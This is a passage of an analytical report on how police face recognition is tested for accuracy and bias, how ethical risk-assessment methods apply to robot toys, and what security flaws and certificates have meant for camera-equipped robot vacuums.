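The laboratory estimated that 35,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street on 14 July 2022. If 20 of them had been on a watchlist of 10,000 photos, police using a threshold of 0.60 could have expected true alerts for 85% of those 20 people (17 alerts) and false alerts for 0.014% of the other 34,980 (4.9 alerts). About 78% of alerts would then have been correct.

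| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 45% |
| 0.58 | 17.6 | 9.4 | 65% |
| 0.60 | 17.0 | 4.9 | 78% |
| 0.62 | 16.4 | under 1.4 | over 92% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would find about two more wanted people and bring about 18 more false alerts.

The number of watchlist members in the crowd matters just as much. If the crowd included 2 instead of 20, the same software at 0.60 would still produce 4.9 false alerts but only 1.7 true ones, so only 26% of alerts would be correct. In one extreme case, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). In Peterborough, police scanned 56,534 faces over two days in 2026 with watchlists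 of fewer than 600 people, and confirmed nine of ten alerts, as McMillan reports.

### Ten false alerts in three million faces

The Met reports a much lower false alert rate than the laboratory estimated. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At the laboratory's rate of 0.014%, it would have had about 420. A stricter threshold than 0.60 could explain the gap, since the laboratory saw no false positives at 0.64. Smaller watchlists would also reduce false alerts.

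A count from the street, though, includes a false alert only if somebody establishes that the match was wrong. It also cannot include watchlist members who walked past without an alert, because nobody knows they were there. The laboratory could measure these misses only because it had sent the participants past the cameras itself.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. That claim is hard to assess without knowing the ethnic composition of the crowds. If half the people scanned were Black and the software erred equally often for everyone, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about once in 18 times. If 30% were Black, it would happen about once in 630.

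### A second supplier and a pause in Essex

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, published in March 2026, tested live software from another company, Corsight, on the video and photos from 2022. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of watchlist members. With 18,000 photos on the watchlist, its estimated false positive rate was about 1 in 5,700. Corsight's thresholds cannot be compared with NEC's because the two companies score faces on different scales.

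The laboratory judged the software equitable at a setting of 55, where only three participants had false alerts. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven false alerts, so a single unusual face can largely determine the result for a whole group.

At 50, the differences between groups became significant, and whether the software passed depended on the size of the watchlist. The testers applied College of Policing guidance, which suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. With 18,000 photos, the estimated rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, so the software failed. With 1,800 photos, it was about 1 in 3,700, so the software passed. The ratio between the groups was the same in both cases. "Equitable" here means that the worst-affected group has few enough errors, even if other groups have fewer.

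That standard is reasonable for a person who passes a camera once, but when a police force scans millions of faces, even a rare error happens regularly, and mostly to people in the same group.

Essex Police, whose equality assessment cites test results for Corsight's software, paused live face recognition after researchers at Cambridge found it significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. Even if every alert is correct, software that recognises Black suspects better than White ones leads police to stop more Black suspects and miss more White ones. The laboratory's test of Corsight pointed in the same direction. At a setting of 55, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, but the difference between groups was not significant. By 20 March the force was preparing to resume after a software update and a policy change, according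 to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026).

### Searches of stored police photos

Police also use face recognition after a crime. An investigator submits an image, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and software looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of this software. They ran fewer than 20,000 in all of 2021, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

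The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test in which the database's software, made by Cognitec, searched about 180,000 custody images for matches to photos of the 2022 participants. The percentage for each group is the share of searches for people not in the test database that returned at least one false match.

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
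|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match found, all groups | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| False match, White men | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |
| False match, White women | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| False match, Asian men | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| False match, Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| False match, Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| False match, Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

The real database is about a hundred times as large, so at any given threshold false matches should be more common in practice.

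These errors affect people whose custody photos the software wrongly returns. Most belong to the same group as the person in the submitted image, so a Black woman police once arrested could become a possible suspect because a camera filmed a different Black woman.

The earlier NEC study also covered stored photos. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* summarised the result as no demographic variation in performance. This was true of the measure used, since the correct person came first in every search. But the testers set no threshold for these searches and did not count false matches as failures. When Mansfield examined wrong matches that scored 0.56 or more, 11 of the 17 people in the submitted photos were Black.

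The Home Office responded to the Cognitec results by buying new software from Idemia and asking the police inspectorate to investigate. Police reissued their training and guidance. Officials said that a trained user and an investigating officer examine every potential match, and that police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the Idemia software found every correct match and produced no false ones for any group across a range of thresholds. In November 2026 the government said forces could start introducing its new software in 2027.

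Police chiefs tried a quicker remedy, which was to raise the threshold. This cut potential matches from 56% to 14%, presumably of searches, according to Briefly's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe this as successful lobbying for a system that police knew to be biased. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which column of the table is closest to actual practice.

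The data protection regulator learned of the bias only shortly before the results came out. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Equal error rates, unequal burdens

Suppose the software made false matches at the same rate, 0.014%, for every group. A visitor who walked past a camera twice in a year would have a 0.03% chance of a false alert, while a commuter who passed it 200 times would have a nearly 3% chance. If police put all their cameras in a district where half of the passers-by were Black, Black people would receive about half of the false alerts, even if they made up only a fifth of the city's residents.

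The watchlist can create a similar imbalance. False matches occur mostly within a demographic group, so a person's risk depends on how many watchlist photos show people from the same group. If a list contains 4,000 photos of Black men and 1,000 of White women, and each photo is equally likely to produce a false match with a passer-by from its own group, a Black man is four times as likely as a White woman to trigger a false alert. The laboratory deliberately used a balanced watchlist, which is the right way to test software but cannot reveal this effect.

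In a test of stored-photo searches with equal numbers of submitted photos from each group and a threshold of 0.7, 37% of the top false matches were Black women and 4% were White men. When the testers reweighted the searches to reflect police arrests, 9% were Black women and 29% were White men. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can affect fairness more than the software's bias does.

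The South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and that the cameras flagged Black Londoners disproportionately. This could happen even with equal error rates if Black people are over-represented on watchlists or in the places where police set up cameras. The Met chooses hotspots using crime data, intelligence and operational experience. This is a legitimate way to look for offenders, but crime data partly reflect where police have looked before. Testing the software for bias therefore cannot show whether the resulting pattern of scanning is fair.

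### Arrests and objections

Police argue that the technology takes dangerous people off the streets. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* puts the total at more than 2,100 by April 2026.

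From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tried out fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. They scanned 470,000 faces, led to 173 arrests and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are solid evidence that the cameras are useful, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the Met chose Croydon partly for its high crime rates, which might have fallen anyway. A comparison with similar areas without cameras would be more informative. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex.

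The group objects more broadly that police treat millions of innocent people as suspects. Passers-by don't consent to the scan, and a sign next to the van offers little choice to someone who has to use that street. The group also points out that most people the Met's system flagged were not wanted for arrest. That does not make those alerts errors, since some watchlists include offenders under court restrictions. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Error rates don't measure proportionality, including whether checking the other 79 justified scanning the crowd.

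Critics also question whether the testing was independent. The Home Office funded the 2023 study through the Met, which supplied the custody photos, the software licence and the cadets. But in 2025 the laboratory published results that embarrassed its clients, which is good evidence that funding did not dictate its findings. The laboratory's later tests reuse the same 400 or so people from the summer of 2022, which is a more serious limitation.

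Procurement is another weak point. Essex Police (2026) list American test results that Corsight provided for its own software during the purchase, alongside later academic studies. Big Brother Watch accuses the force of accepting the company's claims without scrutiny. The group also complained that police still choose the settings after software tests well. It was referring to the 2023 study, whose assurance on false positives holds only at match thresholds of 0.60 and above.

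### Where the law stands

Parliament has never passed a law specifically on live face recognition. Police use it under their general powers, their own policies, and human rights, data protection and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by the campaigner Ed Bridges, partly because the force had no clear criteria for whom to put on watchlists or where to use the cameras.

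Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's September 2024 policy still left officers too much discretion. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026, holding that the policy's limits on purpose, place and watchlist were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants were set to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

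The police won, but the judgment decided only a narrow challenge. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, or that the Met had breached its duty as a public body to consider equality. The court also declined to assess how well the technology works. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, stresses how much the case left unanswered.

On 4 November 2026 the government promised a specific law on police face recognition. It would require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. An independent watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, and a legal code of practice would bind all forces. The government also promised independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. None of this is law yet, but the Met was already planning in June to bring fixed cameras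 to the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

The promised tests concern the technology. *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (Sky News, 2026) reports that the ICO wants forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by the composition of watchlists. Forces would then have to record who is on each list, who walks past and whom officers stop. Recording the ethnicity of passers-by would mean collecting more sensitive data about people whose face data the system is supposed to delete, though observers could estimate the crowd's ethnic mix from a sample without identifying anyone.

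## A robot toy designed and assessed by ethical criteria

Designers of a robot toy have to deal with harms, such as a child's belief that the toy loves her, that are much harder to count than false matches in police face recognition. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) looked for such harms in an imaginary robot teddy bear. In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) extended the work to Purrble, a toy already on sale.

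RoboTed is an imaginary toy bear, which let the researchers combine functions that no single product might have. It has cameras for eyes, which it uses to recognise its owner's face. Touch sensors let it respond to hugs and tickles, and motors in its arms and legs let it crawl. It sings songs and tells stories, which the child can interrupt with questions. A Wi-Fi connection carries the child's speech to a cloud service, which recognises the words and runs the chatbot. In "child minder" mode, parents elsewhere can watch, listen and speak through the bear.

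### BS 8611 and ethical harm

The assessment follows BS 8611, a British standard that Winfield and colleagues call almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. It defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. For example, a robot bear telling a child "I like you" is a hazard, and the harm might be the child's distress when a fault stops the bear from recognising her.

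As in an ordinary safety assessment, the team lists what could go wrong, judges how likely and how acceptable each harm is, and decides what to change. The standard, which is guidance for designers rather than a code of practice, contains a list of 20 hazards, advice on reducing each one, and suggestions for verifying that the measures work.

The researchers used the first edition of BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), published by BSI, the British standards body. BSI withdrew it in March 2023 and replaced it with *BS 8611:2023*, a revision meant to help users better identify ethical risks.

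### Thirteen hazards in one teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues found thirteen hazards in RoboTed. The two physical hazards are tripping over the bear and a battery fire. Three more are environmental and concern materials, repair and recycling. The other eight are psychological or involve privacy and security.

| Hazard | What could happen | Rating | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
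| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | The child cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Announce child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices |
| Over-trust by parents | Parents rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove child-minder mode |
| Uncanny valley | The child finds an almost lifelike toy frightening | Low | Use a cartoon voice and hold early trials with children |
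| Weak security | Hackers take over the sensors and motors | High | Encrypt communications and protect passwords |
| Loss of privacy | Somebody steals images or recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data immediately, in a way that auditors can check |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can find out why the bear harmed a child | High | Build in a secure data logger |

Some of these proposals conflict. A bear that "needs to sleep" encourages children to believe it is alive, which the rule against emotional language is meant to prevent. A plain announcement that playtime is over would limit play without suggesting this. The two proposals for child-minder mode are alternatives, because a bear without the mode has nothing to announce.

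The assessment only partly covers surveillance of the child. It counts theft of recordings as a privacy hazard, but lists listening by parents under over-trust. A child may tell the bear a secret while her parents are listening, or tell it something she is too embarrassed to tell them directly and wrongly assume that they have heard. Winfield and colleagues do not ask whether parents should be listening at all.

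Only two of the thirteen hazards have a check, and both checks are only outlined. One is an audit of data deletion, which would need access to the cloud operator's records. The other is a set of trials to find out whether children are afraid of the bear. The ratings are the team's own judgements and are not based on measurements. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the process is subjective and may miss risks.

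### A recorder for robot accidents

The proposed data logger is an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), such a device continuously records sensor data, the machine's internal state, its decisions, the behaviour of the machine and its operator, and the effects. If a child tripped over RoboTed, an investigator could use the log to find out whether the bear was crawling, whether its cameras had detected the child and whether it had played its warning sound.

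*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), from the British research programme RoboTIPS, proposes a draft open standard for these recorders. An earlier RoboTIPS paper, *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), calls for separate specifications for self-driving vehicles, healthcare robots and toys. It also announces plans to stage three accidents, one with a toy or educational robot, to practise investigating them.

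A recorder in a child's bedroom is hard to reconcile with data minimisation. RoboTed's recorder would store data only inside the toy and keep only the last few hours. That is probably enough to investigate a fall, but a child's dependence on a toy may develop over months, with no single event like an impact to trigger the recorder to save the relevant data. A longer log could hold daily playing time, the mode in use and what the bear said, without the child's voice. Designers would still have to decide which of these measures indicate harm, and the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* identifies choosing measures as the difficult part.

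### A toy with no connection

Purrble, developed by the company Sproutel, is a small plush animal meant to help children calm themselves. Its vibration feels like a racing heart, slows down when a child strokes the toy and eventually becomes a purr. Its only sensors detect touch and motion. The program is a simple counter. In Winfield and colleagues' example, a touch on the back adds one point and turning the toy upside down subtracts 20.

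The team found no privacy or security risks in Purrble. It collects no data and has no network connection, and its software cannot be changed after manufacture, so no update can undo this privacy by architecture. An outsider could check much of this by opening the toy and looking for a camera, a microphone or a radio. With RoboTed's cloud service, by contrast, privacy would depend on the operator deleting the recordings.

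The team still lists seven psychological hazards for Purrble. The most awkward is that a child who comes to depend on the toy, which is meant to reduce anxiety, may become more anxious when the battery dies or a sibling has it. The team suggests a battery indicator and limits on playing time. It also warns that other children might see the toy as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner.

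Deception is missing from this list. The assessment of RoboTed treats a child's belief in the toy's feelings as a hazard, yet Purrble works by seeming to be an anxious creature that needs comfort. The benefit to the child may well justify the pretence, but the assessors should have listed the hazard and argued that the benefit justifies it. Two of the co-authors had also published the research on Purrble's design. They knew the toy well, but an assessment by people who had not worked on it would carry more weight.

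### The Commission's six values

BS 8611 starts from hazards, whereas *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) starts from six values and turns them into tasks for developers. Dainow and Brey wrote the guidance at the European Commission's request, mainly for EU-funded research projects.

They divide development into six phases: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, collecting and preparing data, detailed design, and testing. The table gives examples of the requirements and the phases in which developers work on them.

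| Value | Examples of requirements | Main phases |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency | Do not deceive or manipulate people, or purposely stimulate attachment or addiction | Objectives, high-level design |
| Privacy and data governance | Minimise personal data and make their handling auditable | Data collection, detailed design |
| Fairness | Avoid bias and serve people with different abilities | Data collection, detailed design |
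| Individual, social and environmental well-being | Do not unduly reduce psychological or emotional well-being; consider materials and disposal | Objectives, high-level design |
| Transparency | Make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system | High-level design, testing |
| Accountability and oversight | Plan how to detect, stop and prevent harmful effects; allow independent audits | High-level design, detailed design, testing |

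Developers should assess the ethical risks when they specify requirements, and write a plan that names who is responsible for each task. A project whose aim is fundamentally incompatible with the values should not go ahead. The first phase would be the time to drop RoboTed's child-minder mode, before anyone had designed the rest of the bear around it.

In the last phase, developers should treat an ethical failure as seriously as a software bug. They also have to test whether users understand that they are dealing with a machine and know its limits. This requirement is hard to meet with a talking bear because its users are five years old.

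The word "purposely" weakens the rule on attachment. A company that adjusts a toy to maximise playing time could create attachment without aiming to. Dainow and Brey add that developers should, as far as possible, prevent others from using a system to create attachment, but an inspector would find intentions hard to prove.

Many of the guidance's requirements use a capitalised "MUST", but the guidance has no legal force of its own. Its disclaimer says that it is not official EU guidance, and the approach is optional even for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. The GDPR applies whether or not a project follows the guidance.

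### IEEE 7000 and the people affected

The IEEE 7000 standard, published in 2021, does not start from a fixed list of values. Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the group that wrote it, explains the method with a colleague in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). A specialist called a Value Lead puts three questions to the project team and to representatives of the people affected. Each comes from a different moral theory:

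- **Utilitarianism.** What good and bad effects would the system have if many people used it?
- **Virtue ethics.** How would it affect people's character in the long run?
- **Duty ethics.** Which of the team's own principles, important enough to preserve in society, would it affect?

For a robot bear, parents might name comfort in answer to the first question and patience in answer to the second, since a toy that always responds gives a child little practice in waiting. If a culture has its own moral tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

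In three case studies, participants answering the questions named 16 to 19 values each on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. The team groups the answers under core values and adds aspects from law or philosophy that participants overlooked.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups. Their criteria include whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means to an end, and whether its leaders can take personal responsibility for the chosen priorities. They also take existing ethical guidelines into account.

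Next, the team writes an "ethical value requirement" for each aspect of a core value, ideally with a testable threshold. For informed consent, an aspect of privacy, the requirement might be that a layperson can understand the information immediately. The team enters these requirements in a Value Register and derives technical requirements from them, so that an engineer can trace a button on the screen back to the value behind it. Some requirements are organisational. For example, a help button in a shop's app is useful only if the shop employs enough staff to respond.

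Spiekermann and Winkler warn that ready-made lists of values can distract a team from what people want. Students examined a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had read a list of values named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Others, who had instead visited the shop and talked to customers, decided that the core value was helpfulness. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the list from the effect of meeting customers, because the groups differed in both.

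### A child's agency, from value to pass criterion

Agency is a good value to follow through the whole process because everybody approves of it but few people could say how to test it. The following chain illustrates the process for one aspect of agency, the child's freedom to stop playing. It does not come from any of the published methods.

| Step | Illustration for a robot bear |
|---|---|
| Value | The child's agency |
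| Requirement | The child can end play at any time without pressure from the toy |
| Design feature | When the child says "stop" or presses a paw, the bear says "OK, goodbye" and stays silent until the child restarts it |
| Test | Thirty children aged five to seven each end play ten times over several days, in their own way |
| Pass criterion | The bear falls silent within two seconds in at least 285 of the 300 attempts, including at least eight of ten for every child, and never asks a child to continue |

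Because the condition must hold for every child, it would expose a bear that consistently misunderstands one child's accent. The ban on pleading is strict, but even a test with no pleas would leave some doubt. If the bear pleaded at random in 1% of cases, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no plea in 300 attempts.

A toy could pass this test and still leave a child with little agency. The test measures how the bear responds to a request to stop, but not whether the child would have stopped earlier if the bear had been less appealing. A child who plays for three hours may be enjoying a long story or may be unable to stop, and the log would look the same in both cases.

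Winfield and colleagues point out that there are no agreed measures of over-trust or dependence on a toy, and that the risk varies between cultures and individuals. They recommend involving psychologists or social scientists and a diverse group of users. Researchers could, for example, take the robot toy away from some children for a day and an ordinary teddy bear away from others, then compare their distress. Someone would still have to decide how much extra distress is too much.

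### When parents want to listen

Parents can have good reasons to monitor a child. A toddler may climb out of bed, and a child with epilepsy may have a seizure. But a bear that encourages a child to share secrets and then passes them on to the parents undermines another aspect of the child's agency, the freedom to choose whom to tell.

Using the parents' own voices, as proposed, solves only part of the problem, because a parent who listens silently gives no sign of being there. The bear would also need a signal, perhaps a glowing nose, for as long as the microphone was transmitting. As with the recording light on smart glasses, the child would have to notice the signal and know what it means. Researchers could test this more easily than attachment, by asking each child four times whether a parent can hear, sometimes with the microphone transmitting and sometimes without. A child who guessed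 would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four answers right.

No such test can settle whether parents should be able to turn off the signal light. A parent who suspects that a babysitter is hurting the child would want to listen without anyone in the room knowing. Under IEEE 7000, the company would rank the child's agency and safety instead of treating them as a trade-off. The light would always come on if agency ranked first, but the company might add an off switch if safety did. The result depends heavily on who takes part in the ranking. Parents buy the toy and usually speak for the child, so in this dispute the child needs a separate representative.

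Removing child-minder mode, as Winfield and colleagues suggest, is the best solution for this toy. Parents who need to monitor the room can use a baby monitor, which does not prompt a child to talk about her day. They could still use it to listen to what she tells the bear, but the maker would not have built a toy that both encourages a child to confide in it and transmits what she says.

### Do structured methods change designs?

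The assessment of RoboTed led to changes in the toy bear's design, but nobody planned to build it. Winfield and colleagues recommend washable fur and replaceable parts for Purrble, but do not report that the manufacturer adopted either.

In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with Privy, a privacy assessment tool that leads developers from a product's uses and data needs to its privacy risks and possible remedies. The 24 participants had experience with consumer AI products but were not privacy experts. Half used the tool as a worksheet, and half used an interactive version in which a language model, GPT-4.1, suggested uses and risks and asked questions about remedies. Each participant assessed one of two product ideas, a meeting assistant or a tool for choosing who sees a social media post. They had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to plan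 remedies.

Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. They used a six-point scale, on which 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree".

| Experts' average rating | Worksheet | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are relevant | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risks are severe | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan addresses the risks | 3.35 | 4.37 |
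| The plan is specific to the product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

The language model improved every rating by a statistically significant margin. Lee and colleagues conclude that both versions help non-experts produce good assessments, but the figures for the worksheet support this only for identifying risks. The remedies participants planned with the worksheet scored just below the middle of the scale. Participants were more confident than the experts and considered their plans effective for 56 of the 72 risks across both versions.

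The experiment had no group that worked without Privy, so it cannot show that a structured method is better than none. Participants could also copy the model's suggestions, so the ratings may partly reflect the model's writing instead of the participants' understanding. Ten of the 24 participants changed their minds about the product, seeing more risks or fewer benefits, but nobody went on to build either product.

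The evidence for IEEE 7000's approach has a similar gap. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) studied plans for a digital toy, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system. Participants who used the three moral theories came up with more varied and original values, such as human contact, and proposed ways to reduce ethical problems. Bednar's dissertation describes the participants as students and the toy as a smart teddy bear, and compares the students' ideas with the values in a traditional technology roadmap.

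Organisations have also used the method outside the classroom. The encyclopedia entry *Value-based engineering* lists an evaluation that included Vienna's online platform for citizens, a training provider's new business software, and an ethical assessment of cultured meat and seafood. Comparing one of these systems before and after the exercise would be better evidence of the method's effect than the number of cases listed.

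### Principles that nobody has to follow

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt complains that the hard part of ethics, turning values into good practice, gets "kicked down the road like the proverbial can". Spiekermann replies that IEEE 7000 does this part, because it goes beyond compliance with a list and gives engineers a procedure for turning values into system requirements. The reply is convincing on the problem of vagueness, because engineers can build to a requirement that has a threshold in a Value Register, and testers can check whether the system meets it.

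The method is less convincing where people disagree about the values themselves. Spiekermann and Winkler compare two voice assistants' answers to a user who said "I am so sad" in 2017. Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while Yandex's Russian assistant replied that nobody had said life would be fun. Alexa's answer breaks the rule for RoboTed because it suggests that the assistant has feelings. The Russian answer complies, but few parents would want a toy bear to say it to a crying six-year-old. Dainow and Brey base their six values on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law, which gives them wide support. But two people can support human agency and still disagree about the off switch on the bear's nose. A structured method can produce a decision and record the reasons for it without getting them to agree.

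Enforcement is the bigger problem. IEEE 7000 calls for an organisation's leaders to commit to ethical values, so it works best in companies that already have that commitment and need the standard least. One participant in the Privy study said leadership would decide whether to act on a risk or release the feature anyway. Another expected developers to keep reports of such risks from their bosses, to avoid getting into trouble for having missed something.

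Winfield and colleagues concede that toymakers might not earn an adequate return if they adopted every proposed measure. They see value in a quality mark for responsibly designed robot toys, which could reward more careful companies. They also mention My Friend Cayla, the talking doll that Germany banned. It took a law to stop sales of the doll. An ethical risk assessment might have warned its maker before the doll went on sale, but the maker could have ignored the warning.

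Legally binding checks can supply that force, and the ethical methods could make those checks more useful. If a regulator could demand a toymaker's Value Register, an inspector would have a list of thresholds to test and the names of the people who approved them. The inspector could then give the bear to thirty other children and see whether it stops when they ask.

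## Robot vacuums with cameras and the European compliance checks

A robot vacuum with a camera can steer around cables and pet mess that simpler sensors miss. Many models also map the home, carry microphones and send live video to the owner's phone. Makers promise that only the owner can watch, and often display security certificates as evidence. Ethical design methods for toys are voluntary, but a vacuum sold in the European Union must also meet binding rules on data protection, radio equipment, cybersecurity and AI.

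### From test homes to social media

iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, collected pictures of real rooms to teach its software to recognise obstacles. They came from test versions of its vacuums in the homes of employees and recruited testers. The reporter Eileen Guo told Marketplace that the pictures went to iRobot's servers and then to service providers such as Scale AI, whose gig workers labelled the contents. In a 2020 project, workers in Venezuela shared at least 15 of these pictures in social media groups. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), a follow-up to the magazine's original report of December 2022, says they included a minor and a woman on the toilet.

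iRobot's safeguards were consent forms and contracts. Its test agreement, about 1,300 words long, said that the company might use images for machine learning and promised to vet outside vendors and bind them to strict confidentiality. The copies that testers gave the magazine never mentioned that other people would look at the pictures. A spokesman replied that tests involving labelling had additional terms. Colin Angle, the chief executive, argued that the software could not learn without such images and stressed that they came from people who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures.

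One tester, who works in IT and had expected people to tag the videos, still objected that a contractor had been able to export them. The agreement also relied on one signature per home. It encouraged testers to keep children and anything else sensitive out of the robot's way, which is difficult when the machine drives around the house several times a week.

Testing the vacuum itself would not have exposed this problem, because the pictures leaked from the labellers' screens. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* reports that a security firm hired by Mozilla examined the Roomba i3 in 2022 and found "no issues of any kind", which may well have been true of the device.

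### A PIN that the app checked

In 2024 the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke examined robot vacuums and lawnmowers from the Chinese company Ecovacs. According to SoS-VO's *Ecovacs Home Robots Can Be Hacked to Spy on Their Owners*, anyone with a phone could take over a robot via Bluetooth from up to 450 feet (137 metres) away, then switch on its camera and microphone remotely.

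In October, Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024) reported attacks on several Deebot X2 vacuums in American homes. The attacker used the live camera and remote control to chase pets and shout abuse. One owner, the Minnesota lawyer Daniel Swenson, changed his password, but this didn't help, so he switched the robot off. The attacker may have exploited a weakness other than the Bluetooth one. The headline of PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family* quotes the makers' reply that users "do not need to worry excessively about this".

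Ecovacs also protected live video with a PIN that the owner had to enter in the app. ECOVACS's *Security Advisory* (2024) classifies the flaw in this PIN check as client-side authentication. The app on the phone checked the PIN, so an attacker who bypassed the app could get the video without it. *CVE-2024-52327* (2025), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, places the flaw in the cloud service and rates its severity as medium, noting that the attacker had to be logged in. Ecovacs fixed both the app and the server.

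The US government advisory *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, published by CISA, describes further flaws in the X1, T10 and T20 models. Their software contained a fixed cryptographic key, and the devices downloaded updates without checking their integrity, so an attacker could have sent them malicious software.

Ecovacs itself also used customers' recordings. Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024) summarises an Australian report on the practice. The company's privacy policy allowed it to collect maps, voice recordings, photos and videos for research, and to keep using recordings that owners had deleted in the app.

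### One token, 7,000 vacuums

Early in 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026). DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that he could potentially access live video and sound, and could generate floor plans of the homes.

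DJI's servers treated authentication, which establishes who is asking, as if it were authorisation, which establishes what that person may see. Azdoufal's token was genuine, but the servers did not limit it to his own vacuum.

DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the fault in a routine review in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. DJI has fixed the fault and found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. It attributes the activity it observed mainly to researchers' tests. Azdoufal shared an e-mail from DJI promising him $30,000 for one of his discoveries. DJI confirmed that it had paid a researcher, but did not say for which finding.

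### What the certificates covered

The Romo already had three security certificates from 2025 when DJI found the fault. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* names the issuers and describes what each assessment covered.

| Certificate | Issuer | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices | TÜV SÜD | Core protections such as secure updates and no default passwords |
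| EN 18031, the standard for the EU's radio-equipment rules | TÜV Rheinland | The device's protection of networks and personal data |
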